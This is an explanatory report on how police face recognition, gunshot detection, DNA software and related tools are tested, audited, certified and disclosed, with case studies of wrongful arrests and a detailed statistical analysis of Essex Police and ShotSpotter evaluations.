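# Testing, auditing, certifying and disclosing automated systems used by the police

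## What these systems do and what the three safeguards are

Police forces use software to compare faces, score people and places for risk, detect gunshots, interpret mixed DNA samples, log passing cars and, more recently, draft reports and search case files. The output is usually a suggestion, such as a name, a score, a location or a paragraph of text. An officer, an analyst or a prosecutor then decides what to do with it, and the result can be a stop in the street, an arrest or evidence at trial.

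Governments, courts and police forces have three main ways to oversee this software. An audit assesses a system against stated expectations so that someone has to answer for the result. Certification is a formal statement that a system meets a standard, issued by a recognised body or, where the law allows, by the maker. Disclosure means giving information about a system or its outputs to the public, an oversight body or a person affected.

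Nobody has a full count of the systems police use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, builds a database called the *Atlas of Surveillance* with the University of Nevada, Reno. In August 2026 it held more than 15,000 records from over 6,000 US jurisdictions, though these cover drones and body cameras as well as software. StateScoop's *New 'Justice AI Tracker' watches how police, courts are using AI* reports that Georgetown University researchers tracking the 100 largest US cities found five main uses of AI: face recognition, gun detection, number-plate reading, review of body-camera footage and help with non-emergency calls. The researchers also found that residents often did not know about the tools.

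### The main kinds of system

Face matching software turns a photograph of a face into a numerical template and calculates how similar that template is to others. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer uses an image obtained after an event, such as a shop camera's picture of a thief, to search stored photographs for the most similar faces. Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science. Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers when a similarity score passes a set threshold. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026. WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reports that American police routinely search faces after a crime but have mostly avoided live matching for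 fear of a backlash over privacy.

Risk-scoring software uses past records to estimate how likely something is to happen. Chicago's police kept a "Strategic Subjects List" of people whom a model linked to future gun violence, and some dispatch systems now flag a person as a possible danger to officers before the officers arrive. Other products score places. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, forecast where and when crime was likely so that commanders could send patrols there. Chicago has dropped its list and Los Angeles has dropped PredPol. Even so, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) describes risk assessment and prediction as the most widely deployed class of AI in the field, which also includes the scores courts use when deciding on pretrial release.

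Gunshot detection uses microphones placed around a neighbourhood. Software classifies a bang as a shot or something else, estimates its location from when the sound reached each microphone, and alerts the police, who send a car. The microphones can also pick up conversations, as the US magazine Reason points out about those in Washington, D.C. Chicago cancelled its contract for ShotSpotter, the best-known product.

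Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software on samples that may hold DNA from several people, such as a swab from a shoe. The analyst enters the sample, a reference profile from the suspect and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then weighs two explanations against each other and returns a likelihood ratio (LR). For a mixture of three people it might be:

LR = Pr(DNA results, if the suspect and two unknown people contributed) ÷ Pr(DNA results, if three unknown people contributed)

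An LR of 1,000 means that the results are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the odds of the suspect having contributed are a thousand to one, because those odds also depend on the rest of the case. The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors can change the LR greatly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2025, 91 US laboratories used STRmix, one of the two leading products, and its makers said it had been used in over 690,000 cases worldwide.

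Number-plate readers photograph every passing car and store its plate, make and colour, so that an officer looking for a stolen van can find out which cameras it passed. Common Dreams reported in mid-2026 that more than 5,000 police agencies use Flock Safety, the largest US provider, and that its cameras make over 20 billion scans a month. Police sometimes use a system for purposes other than the one they bought it for. EFF describes plate readers that police promoted as a way to solve the most serious crimes and later used to enforce traffic rules.

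The newest tools use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write and summarise it. Axon's Draft One drafts a police report from body camera audio, which the officer then edits and approves. Longeye searches case files. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 agencies are trying Longeye, and that a detective in Oklahoma City who used to spend about 20 hours a week listening to murder suspects' jail calls now spends fewer than five.

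### How an output becomes police action

Some outputs affect people much sooner than others. When a live facial recognition alert comes in, officers near the camera decide immediately whether to stop someone. A risk score may only send extra patrols to a street, though residents will encounter them. A report drafted by software becomes the officer's official account, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* warns that inaccuracies in it could lead to charges against an innocent person. DNA results face the most formal check, since a US judge may hold a hearing on whether they are reliable enough for a jury to see.

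A retrospective face match usually gets no such hearing, because police treat it as a lead that other evidence must support. This causes problems when nobody looks for that evidence.

That appears to be what happened to Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. A woman had used a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through face recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. West Fargo police passed this on to Fargo detectives, who "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photographs, as Fargo's police chief admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A Fargo detective requested a warrant, and police arrested Lipps outside her home in July 2025.

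She spent more than five months in custody, first in Tennessee, where alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter also had to be resolved, and then in North Dakota on a bond she could not pay. She went free on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. According to her complaint, summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she did not look like the woman on the footage and had never been to North Dakota.

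The software may well have matched the photograph on the card correctly. A fraudster can put anyone's photograph on a fake identity card, so a correct match may identify someone other than the person at the bank counter. If the match was correct, no accuracy test of the software would have caught the mistake, which was in what one police force assumed about another's search. Fargo's police chief did not know that West Fargo had face recognition, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

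Police can also receive outputs from systems run by private groups. For about two years, officers in New Orleans got live phone alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit fed by some 200 cameras that residents and businesses had put up on private property. The city had restricted police use of face recognition in 2022, but the rules were written on the assumption that the police would do the searching, as The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) explains.

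Lipps found out that software had picked her, but many people never do. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) used records from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, and about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that the technology had been used. The department replied that some of these searches had another purpose, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts. In Louisiana, a detective swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, but the source was a face search. Reid spent six days in jail over purchases in a state he said he had never visited.

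Judges may also be unaware that police used the software. In a Cleveland murder case, a search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. The affidavit for a warrant to search his home mentioned neither the software nor the other faces. The appeal ruling, *State v. Tolbert* (2025), quotes the affidavit as saying that police had "received an identification" through a regional intelligence centre. The trial judge threw out the warrant for a second time in January 2026, and the State has appealed again, according to *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), a page by the ACLU of Ohio, which supported Tolbert in court.

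People whom software scores as threats may also get no notice, explanation or way to appeal, as Warren and colleagues note. New York's police did not notify the people they entered in a database of supposed gang members. The Oklahoma City detective who uses Longeye regards its results as "work product", which she would probably not have to disclose.

The known errors are therefore a poor guide to the real number. As of June 2026, over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years had been linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. This count can include only cases where somebody found out about the match, and it leaves out everyone whom police stopped, questioned and let go.

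Courts have begun to respond. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors must disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case, as EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reports. In November a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue the detective who had allegedly arrested him on a face match alone, and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, as described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the detective's department already had a policy that a match was only a lead, so a written policy was evidently not enough to prevent such an arrest.

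### What each safeguard can and cannot establish

Police can stop, search and jail people who never chose to deal with the software and cannot switch to another provider. An error can also do much more harm than a bad shopping recommendation. One error led to Lipps losing months of freedom and, by her account, her home and her car.

An audit checks whether a system does what it should in the conditions where police use it. Much of the evidence comes from validation, which means testing a method before use to show where it works and where it doesn't. A test becomes part of an audit when someone has set out what the system should achieve and someone is accountable if it falls short. The findings apply only to the version, equipment and purpose that the auditor examined, so a plate reader that reliably finds stolen cars may be a poor basis for traffic tickets. An audit has no effect unless someone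 acts on it, and a weak one can do harm by lending credibility to a bad system, which researchers call "audit washing".

The value of an audit depends heavily on who does it. The maker knows the code and can run tests that nobody else can, but it has a product to sell. The police force or laboratory that uses the system can test it with its own staff and equipment, both of which affect the results, but it may have past cases to defend. In the United States, the developer of DNA software validates the program, and each laboratory validates it again before using it in casework. Jin and colleagues treat the laboratory's study as an audit even though the definition they adopt requires an "independent" assessment, and a laboratory may not be fully independent when it assesses its own methods.

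Outside bodies have less at stake in the results, and often less access to the systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face matching programs from many makers. California's state auditor examined CalGang, the state's gang database, and found questionable and outdated records. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, studied Chicago's list and did not find that the people on it were more likely than others to become victims of gun violence.

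Certification condenses test results into a statement that a buyer or a judge can use without repeating the tests. It differs from accreditation, which formally recognizes that a laboratory or assessor is competent to do a given kind of test. An accredited laboratory can still buy a poor program. A certificate's value also depends on what the standard requires. Jin and colleagues read five validation reports on DNA software and judged that all five could pass as compliant with the US standard while falling short of its aims. A certificate also cannot settle a particular case. Federal courts excluded DNA results in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* because the samples lay outside the range in which the laboratories had shown the software to work.

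Disclosure lets people learn that police used a system, which one it was and what it returned, but it cannot show that the output was correct. Francisco Arteaga, whom police in New Jersey identified through a face search, asked for the program's error rate, the full list of possible matches and the qualifications of the person who had chosen him from that list. Nobody can disclose an error rate that was never measured or a list that was never kept, so disclosure depends on testing and record-keeping done before a defendant asks.

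### The order of the work

Testers first measure how often a system is wrong. They then have to test it together with the officers who use it, since the officers may be the ones who make the mistake, as they were in Fargo. Next, testers examine the reasoning behind individual outputs and check whether the stored records let an outsider reconstruct why the software returned a particular face or sentence. A certifying body can then compare the results with a standard.

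These safeguards achieve little unless the auditor has enough independence, access and legal power, and a rule sets out what happens when the findings are bad. A police force can announce at any time that it uses a system, but it can publish error rates and outcomes only after someone has collected them. Lawmakers then have to decide what the force may withhold. Evidence is also needed on whether disclosure increases public trust in the police.

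## Measuring how often a system is wrong

A reliability test starts from a claim that the results could contradict. A testable claim names the setting and the conditions. For example, a maker might claim that a live facial recognition system with a watchlist of 2,000 people, used on a busy street in daylight, will alert on at least 85% of the people on the list who walk past and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. "The software is highly accurate" is too vague to test, because almost any result is compatible with it.

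The testers then need inputs whose correct answers they already know. For a gunshot detector, they could fire a gun at recorded times and places, and set off fireworks to see whether the detector mistakes them for gunshots. For DNA software, they can mix samples from volunteers, so that they know who contributed and how much. The inputs should resemble what police will feed the system, including sound from noisy streets, degraded DNA samples and photos of people in sunglasses.

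Records of ordinary police use cannot replace such a test. They can show some of the false alerts, because officers often discover the mistake when they stop the person and check. But nobody finds out when the cameras miss a wanted person, so the records cannot show what share of wanted people were missed.

Testers measure that share by planting people in the crowd. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes one such test. Essex Police, a force east of London, uses this software in its camera vans. The test used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The testers had placed 401 recruits from acting agencies and the police cadets among the shoppers, and each recruit walked past the cameras about ten times. The testers logged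 each walk using a barcode on the recruit's badge, so they knew who was walking past in 3,988 cases.

The laboratory later ran this video through Corsight's software twice. In the first run, the watchlist held a fresh photograph of each recruit among about 180,000 police custody photographs, so the software should have matched every recruit to their own picture. In the second run, the laboratory left the recruits' photographs out, so any alert on a recruit was wrong. The two runs produce two rates:

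True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database

False positive identification rate = searches that wrongly return someone ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

Here each walk counts as one search. A single "accuracy" figure mixes the two kinds of error and can make a useless system look good. If 20 of 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, software that never raises an alert is correct for 99.8% of them.

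Testers also have to say how they classify a search that returns somebody else when the right person is in the database, because this choice can change the false positive rate they publish from the same results. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated faces, counts this as a false positive. The laboratory's false positive rate leaves it out, because that rate covers only people who are absent from the database.

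### What the threshold does

Raising the threshold prevents false alerts but makes the software miss more of the people police are looking for. These are the National Physical Laboratory's results with 180,000 images on the watchlist:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False alerts (number) | False positive rate, all recruits | Black recruits | White recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
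| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The right threshold depends on how the system is used. Police searching for a missing child may accept more false alerts than police looking for shoplifters. But testers should fix the threshold before they see the results, or publish results for the whole range as the laboratory did, because otherwise someone can pick the threshold that makes the system look best.

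A threshold tested on one program may also not suit another. Essex Police once said it would set its system "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across ethnic groups. Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from tests of software made by NEC, not by Essex's supplier, Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A score of 0.6 from NEC's program is not necessarily equivalent to a score of 60 from Corsight's. Essex has used a threshold of 55 since August 2024.

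In a test of another program, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) explains that searches of stored photographs have a second setting, the number of best matches to return. If the operator sets no threshold and asks for ten candidates, the software returns ten faces whether or not the person is in the database, so the false positive rate is 100%. A list of candidates is therefore weak evidence, as in the Cleveland murder case, where the eight photographs could not all have shown the killer.

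### From error rates to alerts on the street

The laboratory's headline false positive rate for Corsight at threshold 55 is 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700. The laboratory calculated this rate from the 0.17% in the table, which it measured using a far longer watchlist than any police deployment had used. It divided that result by ten to scale it down to a list of 18,000.

The scaling is reasonable. The software compares each face with every image on the list, so every added image is another chance of a wrong match. If *p* is the chance that one comparison goes wrong, and *N* is the number of images, then:

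False positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p, as long as N × p is small

A rate of 0.17% over 180,000 images puts *p* at about one in a hundred million. A list of 18,000 then gives 0.017%, and a list of 1,800 gives 0.0017%, or about 1 in 57,000. The true positive rate barely moves, since the right photograph is on the list in every case. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.)

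Suppose that 10,000 people pass the cameras, that the list holds 18,000 images and that 20 of the passers-by are on it:

Correct alerts = 20 × 0.89 ≈ 18

False alerts = 9,980 × 0.00017 ≈ 1.7

About nine alerts in ten are correct. But if only one of the 10,000 people is on the list, the software will probably find that person, giving 0.89 correct alerts on average, and will still give 1.7 false ones. About two alerts in three are then false, even though the software is the same, because a smaller share of the crowd is on the list. Statisticians call this share the base rate.

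Police and their critics can quote very different numbers about the same system and both be right. University of Essex researchers watched six trials by London's Metropolitan Police and found that eight of 42 matches were correct. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate". That figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, and the share of passers-by who set off a false alert would have been much smaller. Even the 81% may be too high, because Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* describes the eight as the matches that reviewers could confirm, and some of the others may have been unconfirmed rather than wrong.

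Short watchlists greatly reduce false alerts. The lists that Essex Police published for its 2026 deployments held about 1,900 to 2,600 images. With 2,000 images, 10,000 passers-by would set off about 0.2 false alerts. Even if just one of those passers-by were on the list, fewer than one alert in five would be false.

National police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 faces scanned, and Essex Police (2026) has adopted that limit. The limit is loose enough that it would have allowed 39 false alerts at a deployment in Southend in October 2024, where cameras scanned 39,401 faces. Jennings (2026), an Essex detective superintendent, reports in *Equality impact assessment* that the deployment produced five alerts, one of them false. A fifth of the alerts were therefore wrong, even though the force was far below the limit.

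Forgetting the length of the list can also distort the choice of threshold. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* records that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told the force that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, which was "not necessarily worth" it. The 0.23% must come from the 180,000-image list, because with 18,000 images the entire false positive rate at threshold 50 is only about 0.05%. With the roughly 2,000 images that Essex uses, the increase would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces, a much better trade-off than the one the force rejected.

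Essex Police makes a similar mistake on its public web page. It puts the chance of a false alert at "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure comes from the longest list in the laboratory's test, and the one in 57,000 figure comes from the shortest.

### How much a small test can establish

Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be:

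(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

A system that is wrong once in every hundred uses would still get through a test of 300 trials without an error about one time in 20. After such a result, testers can say with 95% confidence, the usual standard, only that the error rate is below about 1%. For any test without errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately.

The shortcut helps to judge announcements of perfect results. After Essex resumed its deployments in April 2026, the company announced 353,000 scanned faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If officers caught every error, the true rate is probably below 1 in 118,000, which is very good. A clean result from a few hundred people is much weaker evidence. When the laboratory tested NEC's software on the same 2022 recruits,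 it found no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64. ID Tech Wire concluded that the possibility of demographic bias was "completely eliminated" at that setting, which a test of that size cannot show.

Dividing by the number of trials also assumes that the trials are independent, which repeated walks by one person are not. Someone who looks like a person on the watchlist will probably still look like them on the next walk. In the Corsight test, all seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people, and the group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. The effective sample size for false alerts is therefore closer to 401, the number of people, than to 3,988, the number of walks.

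This matters most when testers compare ethnic groups, because each group is smaller still. At a threshold of 55, the false positive rate was 0.54% for Black recruits, 0.10% for Asian recruits and zero for white recruits. The National Physical Laboratory found these differences were not statistically significant, meaning gaps this large could easily arise by chance even if the software treated the groups alike. It therefore judged the software "equitable" at that setting.

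It also wrote that there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference. Two of the 111 Black recruits (1.8%) set off a false alert. None of the 168 white recruits did, but the true share for white people could also be as high as 1.8% (three divided by 168). The results are therefore consistent with either equal treatment or a large gap.

Lower thresholds produce more errors, which makes differences between groups easier to detect. At a threshold of 50, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white recruits was significant. At 40, the rate was 7.0% for Black recruits and 0.3% for white recruits, and for Black women it was 10.2%. The software computes the same scores whatever the threshold, so the gap probably persists at 55 but there are too few errors to detect it. NEC's software showed the same pattern, with significantly more false alerts for Black people at thresholds of 0.58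 and below.

The laboratory could fairly argue that the gap hardly matters for Essex because errors are so rare. With a watchlist of 2,000 images, the estimated rate for Black women at threshold 55 is about one false alert in 11,000 walks. But with 18,000 images it rises to about one in 1,200, which is barely within the national limit, and the estimate depends entirely on one woman. A force that lengthens its watchlist therefore cannot keep relying on the result for the shorter list.

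The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) uses similar wording. It covers the program chosen for a new national search service and reports settings with "no significant demographic variation". To judge this claim, a reader needs the number of people in each group, the number of errors and the largest gap that the test could have missed.

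Scanning millions of faces may still produce too few errors to compare error rates between groups. According to the AI Incident Database, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from 3.1 million faces, and eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority. If half of the people scanned belonged to minorities, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, so the figures suggest a higher error rate for minorities but fall well short of proving it.

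### Two tests of the same software

Essex Police also commissioned a field study from Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups walked past the cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford while the vans were in use. Biometric Update reports that the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at threshold 55. The laboratory's figure at the same threshold was 89%.

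In both studies, the system correctly identified a higher proportion of Black people than white people. In the Cambridge study, the difference was about ten percentage points and statistically significant, and the system also identified men more often than women. In the laboratory's test, the rates were 90.8% for Black recruits and 87.6% for white recruits, and the widest gap was between Black men (94.3%) and white men (86.5%). The laboratory did not find these differences significant. It also noted that more Black recruits had come on 28 July, the day with the best results overall, which would widen the gap.

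The laboratory found no significant gap between Black and white people, but its standard errors are again consistent with a true gap anywhere from about one point in favour of white people to seven in favour of Black people. Its result therefore does not refute Cambridge's finding of a gap, though it suggests a smaller one.

The true positive rate covers only people on a watchlist, so a higher rate for Black people puts those on the list at a disadvantage. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who passes the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. This is unfair in a different way from stopping innocent people, and a test that measured only false alerts would miss it.

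The accounts of Cambridge's false alerts conflict. Wilding and Booth report that the system misidentified six people, four of them Black, although only a quarter of the participants were Black. The study called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Indeed, if every participant had been equally at risk, four or more of the six would be Black just under 4% of the time. Yet Jennings reports that the study found no disparity in incorrect identifications at threshold 55. Both accounts could be right if most of the six errors came at lower thresholds. Essex Police nevertheless told the public that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, without mentioning that four of the six people misidentified were Black.

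The gap between 51% and 89% also needs explaining. In November 2025 the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, suggested that the force bring both research teams together to find out why their results differed. The force did not explain the difference in its later summary. It left out the 50.7% figure and said that both studies showed the algorithm performing "at a high level".

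The most likely reason is that the two studies tested different things. The laboratory tested the software on video from other forces' cameras, while Cambridge tested Essex's whole installation, with its own cameras and vans, on a street in February. The laboratory had photographed its recruits face-on and in even light on the day they walked, and the organisers had asked them not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. The weather was sunny. Even in these conditions, the software's true positive rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments.

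An episode in Essex's records supports this explanation. After the false alert in Southend, the force replayed that day's footage with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. Going by the laboratory's results, this should have raised the true positive rate only from 89% to 95%. Instead, the software picked out four people in addition to the four it had correctly identified on the day. Jennings writes that the extra four looked like people on the watchlist, though the comparison was "not conclusive". If they were, the live system had found at most half of the listed people who walked past, which is close to Cambridge's figure. Eight people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that faces score lower on Essex's cameras than in the laboratory's video.

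Lower scores would also mean fewer false alerts, which may help to explain why the force recorded fewer than the laboratory's rate predicts. Jennings counts four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, while the laboratory's rate, scaled to a list of 2,000, predicts about 50. The force may also have missed some errors, or counted some passers-by more than once. But the number of faces is uncertain, because the Essex Police web page gives "more than 108,000" for the same 76 deployments. On that count, the force had about twice as many false alerts as the laboratory's rate predicts.

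Cambridge's study is the better guide to how many wanted people the Essex vans find. Its results would reduce the 18 correct alerts in the earlier example to ten. The laboratory's test is better for comparing programs and studying false alerts, because its very large watchlist produced enough false alerts to count. Neither describes exactly the system Essex uses today. The force paused its deployments over Cambridge's results, Corsight changed the algorithm, and new settings now reject small images.

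### What NIST scores say about police images

Before this, Essex had relied on test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the supplier sent during procurement. NIST tests programs on large collections of official photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, and its results help tell strong programs from weak ones under identical conditions.

The 2022 results that Essex received were for an earlier Corsight program. NIST had measured how often that program wrongly judged photographs of two different people to show the same person. At a threshold where this happened in 1 in 1,000 comparisons of white men, the rate was 0.7 in 1,000 for Black men, 0.5 for white women and 1.1 for Black women. Jennings describes this as the smallest difference between groups of any program tested at the time.

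But a rate of 1 in 1,000 per comparison is far too high for a watchlist. With 2,000 images on the list, roughly 86% of innocent passers-by would set off an alert. Police have to run the software at a much stricter setting, and similar error rates across groups at the lenient setting do not guarantee similar rates at the strict one. When the laboratory tested Corsight's later version on street video, Black women had about 30 times the false positive rate of white men at threshold 40. This result does not contradict NIST's, because the version, the images and the type of search all differed, but it shows that Essex could learn little from the NIST figures about how the software would perform with its own cameras.

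The pictures that police search with are often much worse than a mugshot. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, cites forensic guidance that facial recognition software works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and notes that smaller faces can significantly degrade the performance of even the best systems. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that British police inspectors found officers searching with blurred images and images containing several faces. To measure the error rate of such searches, a force has to test with similar images, at its own threshold and against a database as large as its own.

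Essex Police blames poor images for all four of its false alerts, although it rated one of the images as reasonable quality. In that case, the person officers stopped looked similar to the person in the image. The Southend alert came from a thumbnail on the watchlist, and another came from a 1.9-kilobyte file that the system should have rejected. The fourth came from a large file that showed a missing child from the side. The software matched it to the wrong person with a score of 75, whereas no false alert scored above 61 in the laboratory's test, which used face-on photographs.

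## Testing the system together with the officers who use it

Accurate software can be part of an unreliable procedure. A gunshot detector may recognise a real shot and locate it correctly, but the officers who respond may arrive too late, or search a man who happened to be walking past. Tests of the microphones would miss both problems, so testers have to follow the whole procedure, from the alert to what happens to the people on the street.

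They can trace real alerts to their outcomes, plant wrong suggestions to see whether officers accept them, and compare policing with and without the tool. In each case they have to choose an outcome to measure, and every choice hides something. These are the main options for gunshot detection:

| Outcome measured | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Test shots detected and located | How well the sensors work | How often fireworks cause alerts |
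| Alerts after which officers find evidence | How often a response gives police something to use | Real shots that left no trace |
| Stops and searches after alerts | The burden on residents | Stops that officers did not record or link to an alert |
| Time taken to reach gunfire | Whether police arrive sooner | Delays to other emergencies |
| Shootings and deaths | Whether people are safer | Small effects, and other causes of a change |

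### What police find when they arrive

ShotSpotter's software flags a loud bang, and an employee of its maker, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The Pittsburgh police ran a live-fire test of the system for *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), a study by employees of the maker who also owned part of the company. Such a test can measure how many shots the system detects and how closely it locates them, but not how many alerts on an ordinary night come from fireworks.

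The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) used dispatchers' records to check the outcome codes for all 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. In 4,556 cases (9.1%), the code was for an offence that probably involved a gun.

The percentage depends on how the inspectors handled incomplete and duplicate records. No outcome was on file for 8,346 alerts, and leaving these out raises the figure to 10.9%. Even if all of them had been gun crimes, the figure would be only 26%. The inspectors also kept alerts that dispatchers had marked as duplicates, so one shooting could count as several alerts.

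The codes are imperfect too. More than 1,000 of the 4,556 were for unlawful use or possession of a weapon, which suggests that officers found a gun but not that anyone had fired it. But the count also leaves out 766 cases of criminal damage to vehicles and other property, and bullets may have caused some of that damage.

The inspectors also matched 1,056 alerts to reports of street stops covering 1,740 people. Officers patted somebody down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The real number of stops was probably higher, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had a reference number that matched no alert.

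The inspectors read 72 of those unmatched reports. In ten, officers cited the frequent alerts in the area, rather than a particular alert, to help justify what they did. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. False alerts can therefore affect people long afterwards, by giving a neighbourhood a reputation for gunfire.

The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, reports that alerts led to no more enforcement than 911 calls did. But sensors send police to many incidents that nobody called about, so total stops could still rise.

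### Whether missing evidence means no shot

The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found similar results. Of 940 alerts from June 2023, police confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, attributed 47 (5%) to other causes such as firecrackers, and could not tell whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. Across the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. In June, officers spent at least 427 hours on alerts they did not confirm, counting only one officer per alert.

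SoundThinking still met its contractual target in most boroughs, because the formula leaves out false alarms:

Performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings dismissed as other noises)

Every alert counts as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed another five, so it scored 78% against a target of 90%. It would have reached the target by sending 165 more alerts, even if all of them were for fireworks.

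Counting only confirmed shootings gives a very different result. If police confirmed 20% of those 105 alerts, the highest share in any month the auditors sampled, the system would have detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%. The true detection rate could be higher, because some unconfirmed alerts were probably real, or lower, because police never hear about some shootings the system misses.

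SoundThinking (2024) replied that a lack of evidence does not mean there was no shot. Revolvers do not eject their casings, some people shoot from cars, wounded victims leave and witnesses refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts and argued that anyone could recognise them as gunfire. The New York police made much the same argument.

They are right that an unconfirmed alert may still be a real shot. But this means that anywhere from 13% to 95% of the June alerts could have been real shots, so the figures cannot support the company's description of its product as "incredibly accurate" either. The evidence from Detroit is also inconclusive. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, concludes that the system did not help police there respond to a higher share of gunfire, but concedes that nobody has estimated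 how much gunfire there was.

Independent experts could narrow the range by listening to recordings from a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mixed with known gunshots and known fireworks, without being told which were which. The recordings SoundThinking sent cannot settle the question, because the company chose them.

The New York audit also gives a rough idea of what the sensors add. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so police might not have known about those without an alert. That is one such shooting for every 28 alerts. However, a 911 call was one way to confirm a shooting, so unreported shootings were less likely to be counted.

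### Comparing with policing without the tool

While officers are responding to an alert, even a correct one, they cannot answer another call. Chicago's police were responding to about 70 alerts a day, which took around 75 hours of officers' time.

Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, estimated how this affected other emergencies. Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts, at different times. The economists compared the change in response times in districts that had just received sensors with the change over the same period in districts without them. This removes the effect of citywide changes, provided that response times in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

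After the sensors were introduced, dispatchers took about a minute longer (23%) to find an officer for the most urgent 911 calls, and officers arrived about two minutes later (13%). These calls also became 9% less likely to end in an arrest. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty, as one would expect if alerts were taking up officers' time. The published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), gives almost the same results.

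The evidence is weaker for arrival times than for dispatch times, because about 45% of arrival times were missing. Chicago also opened new analysis centres in its police districts around the time it installed the sensors, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

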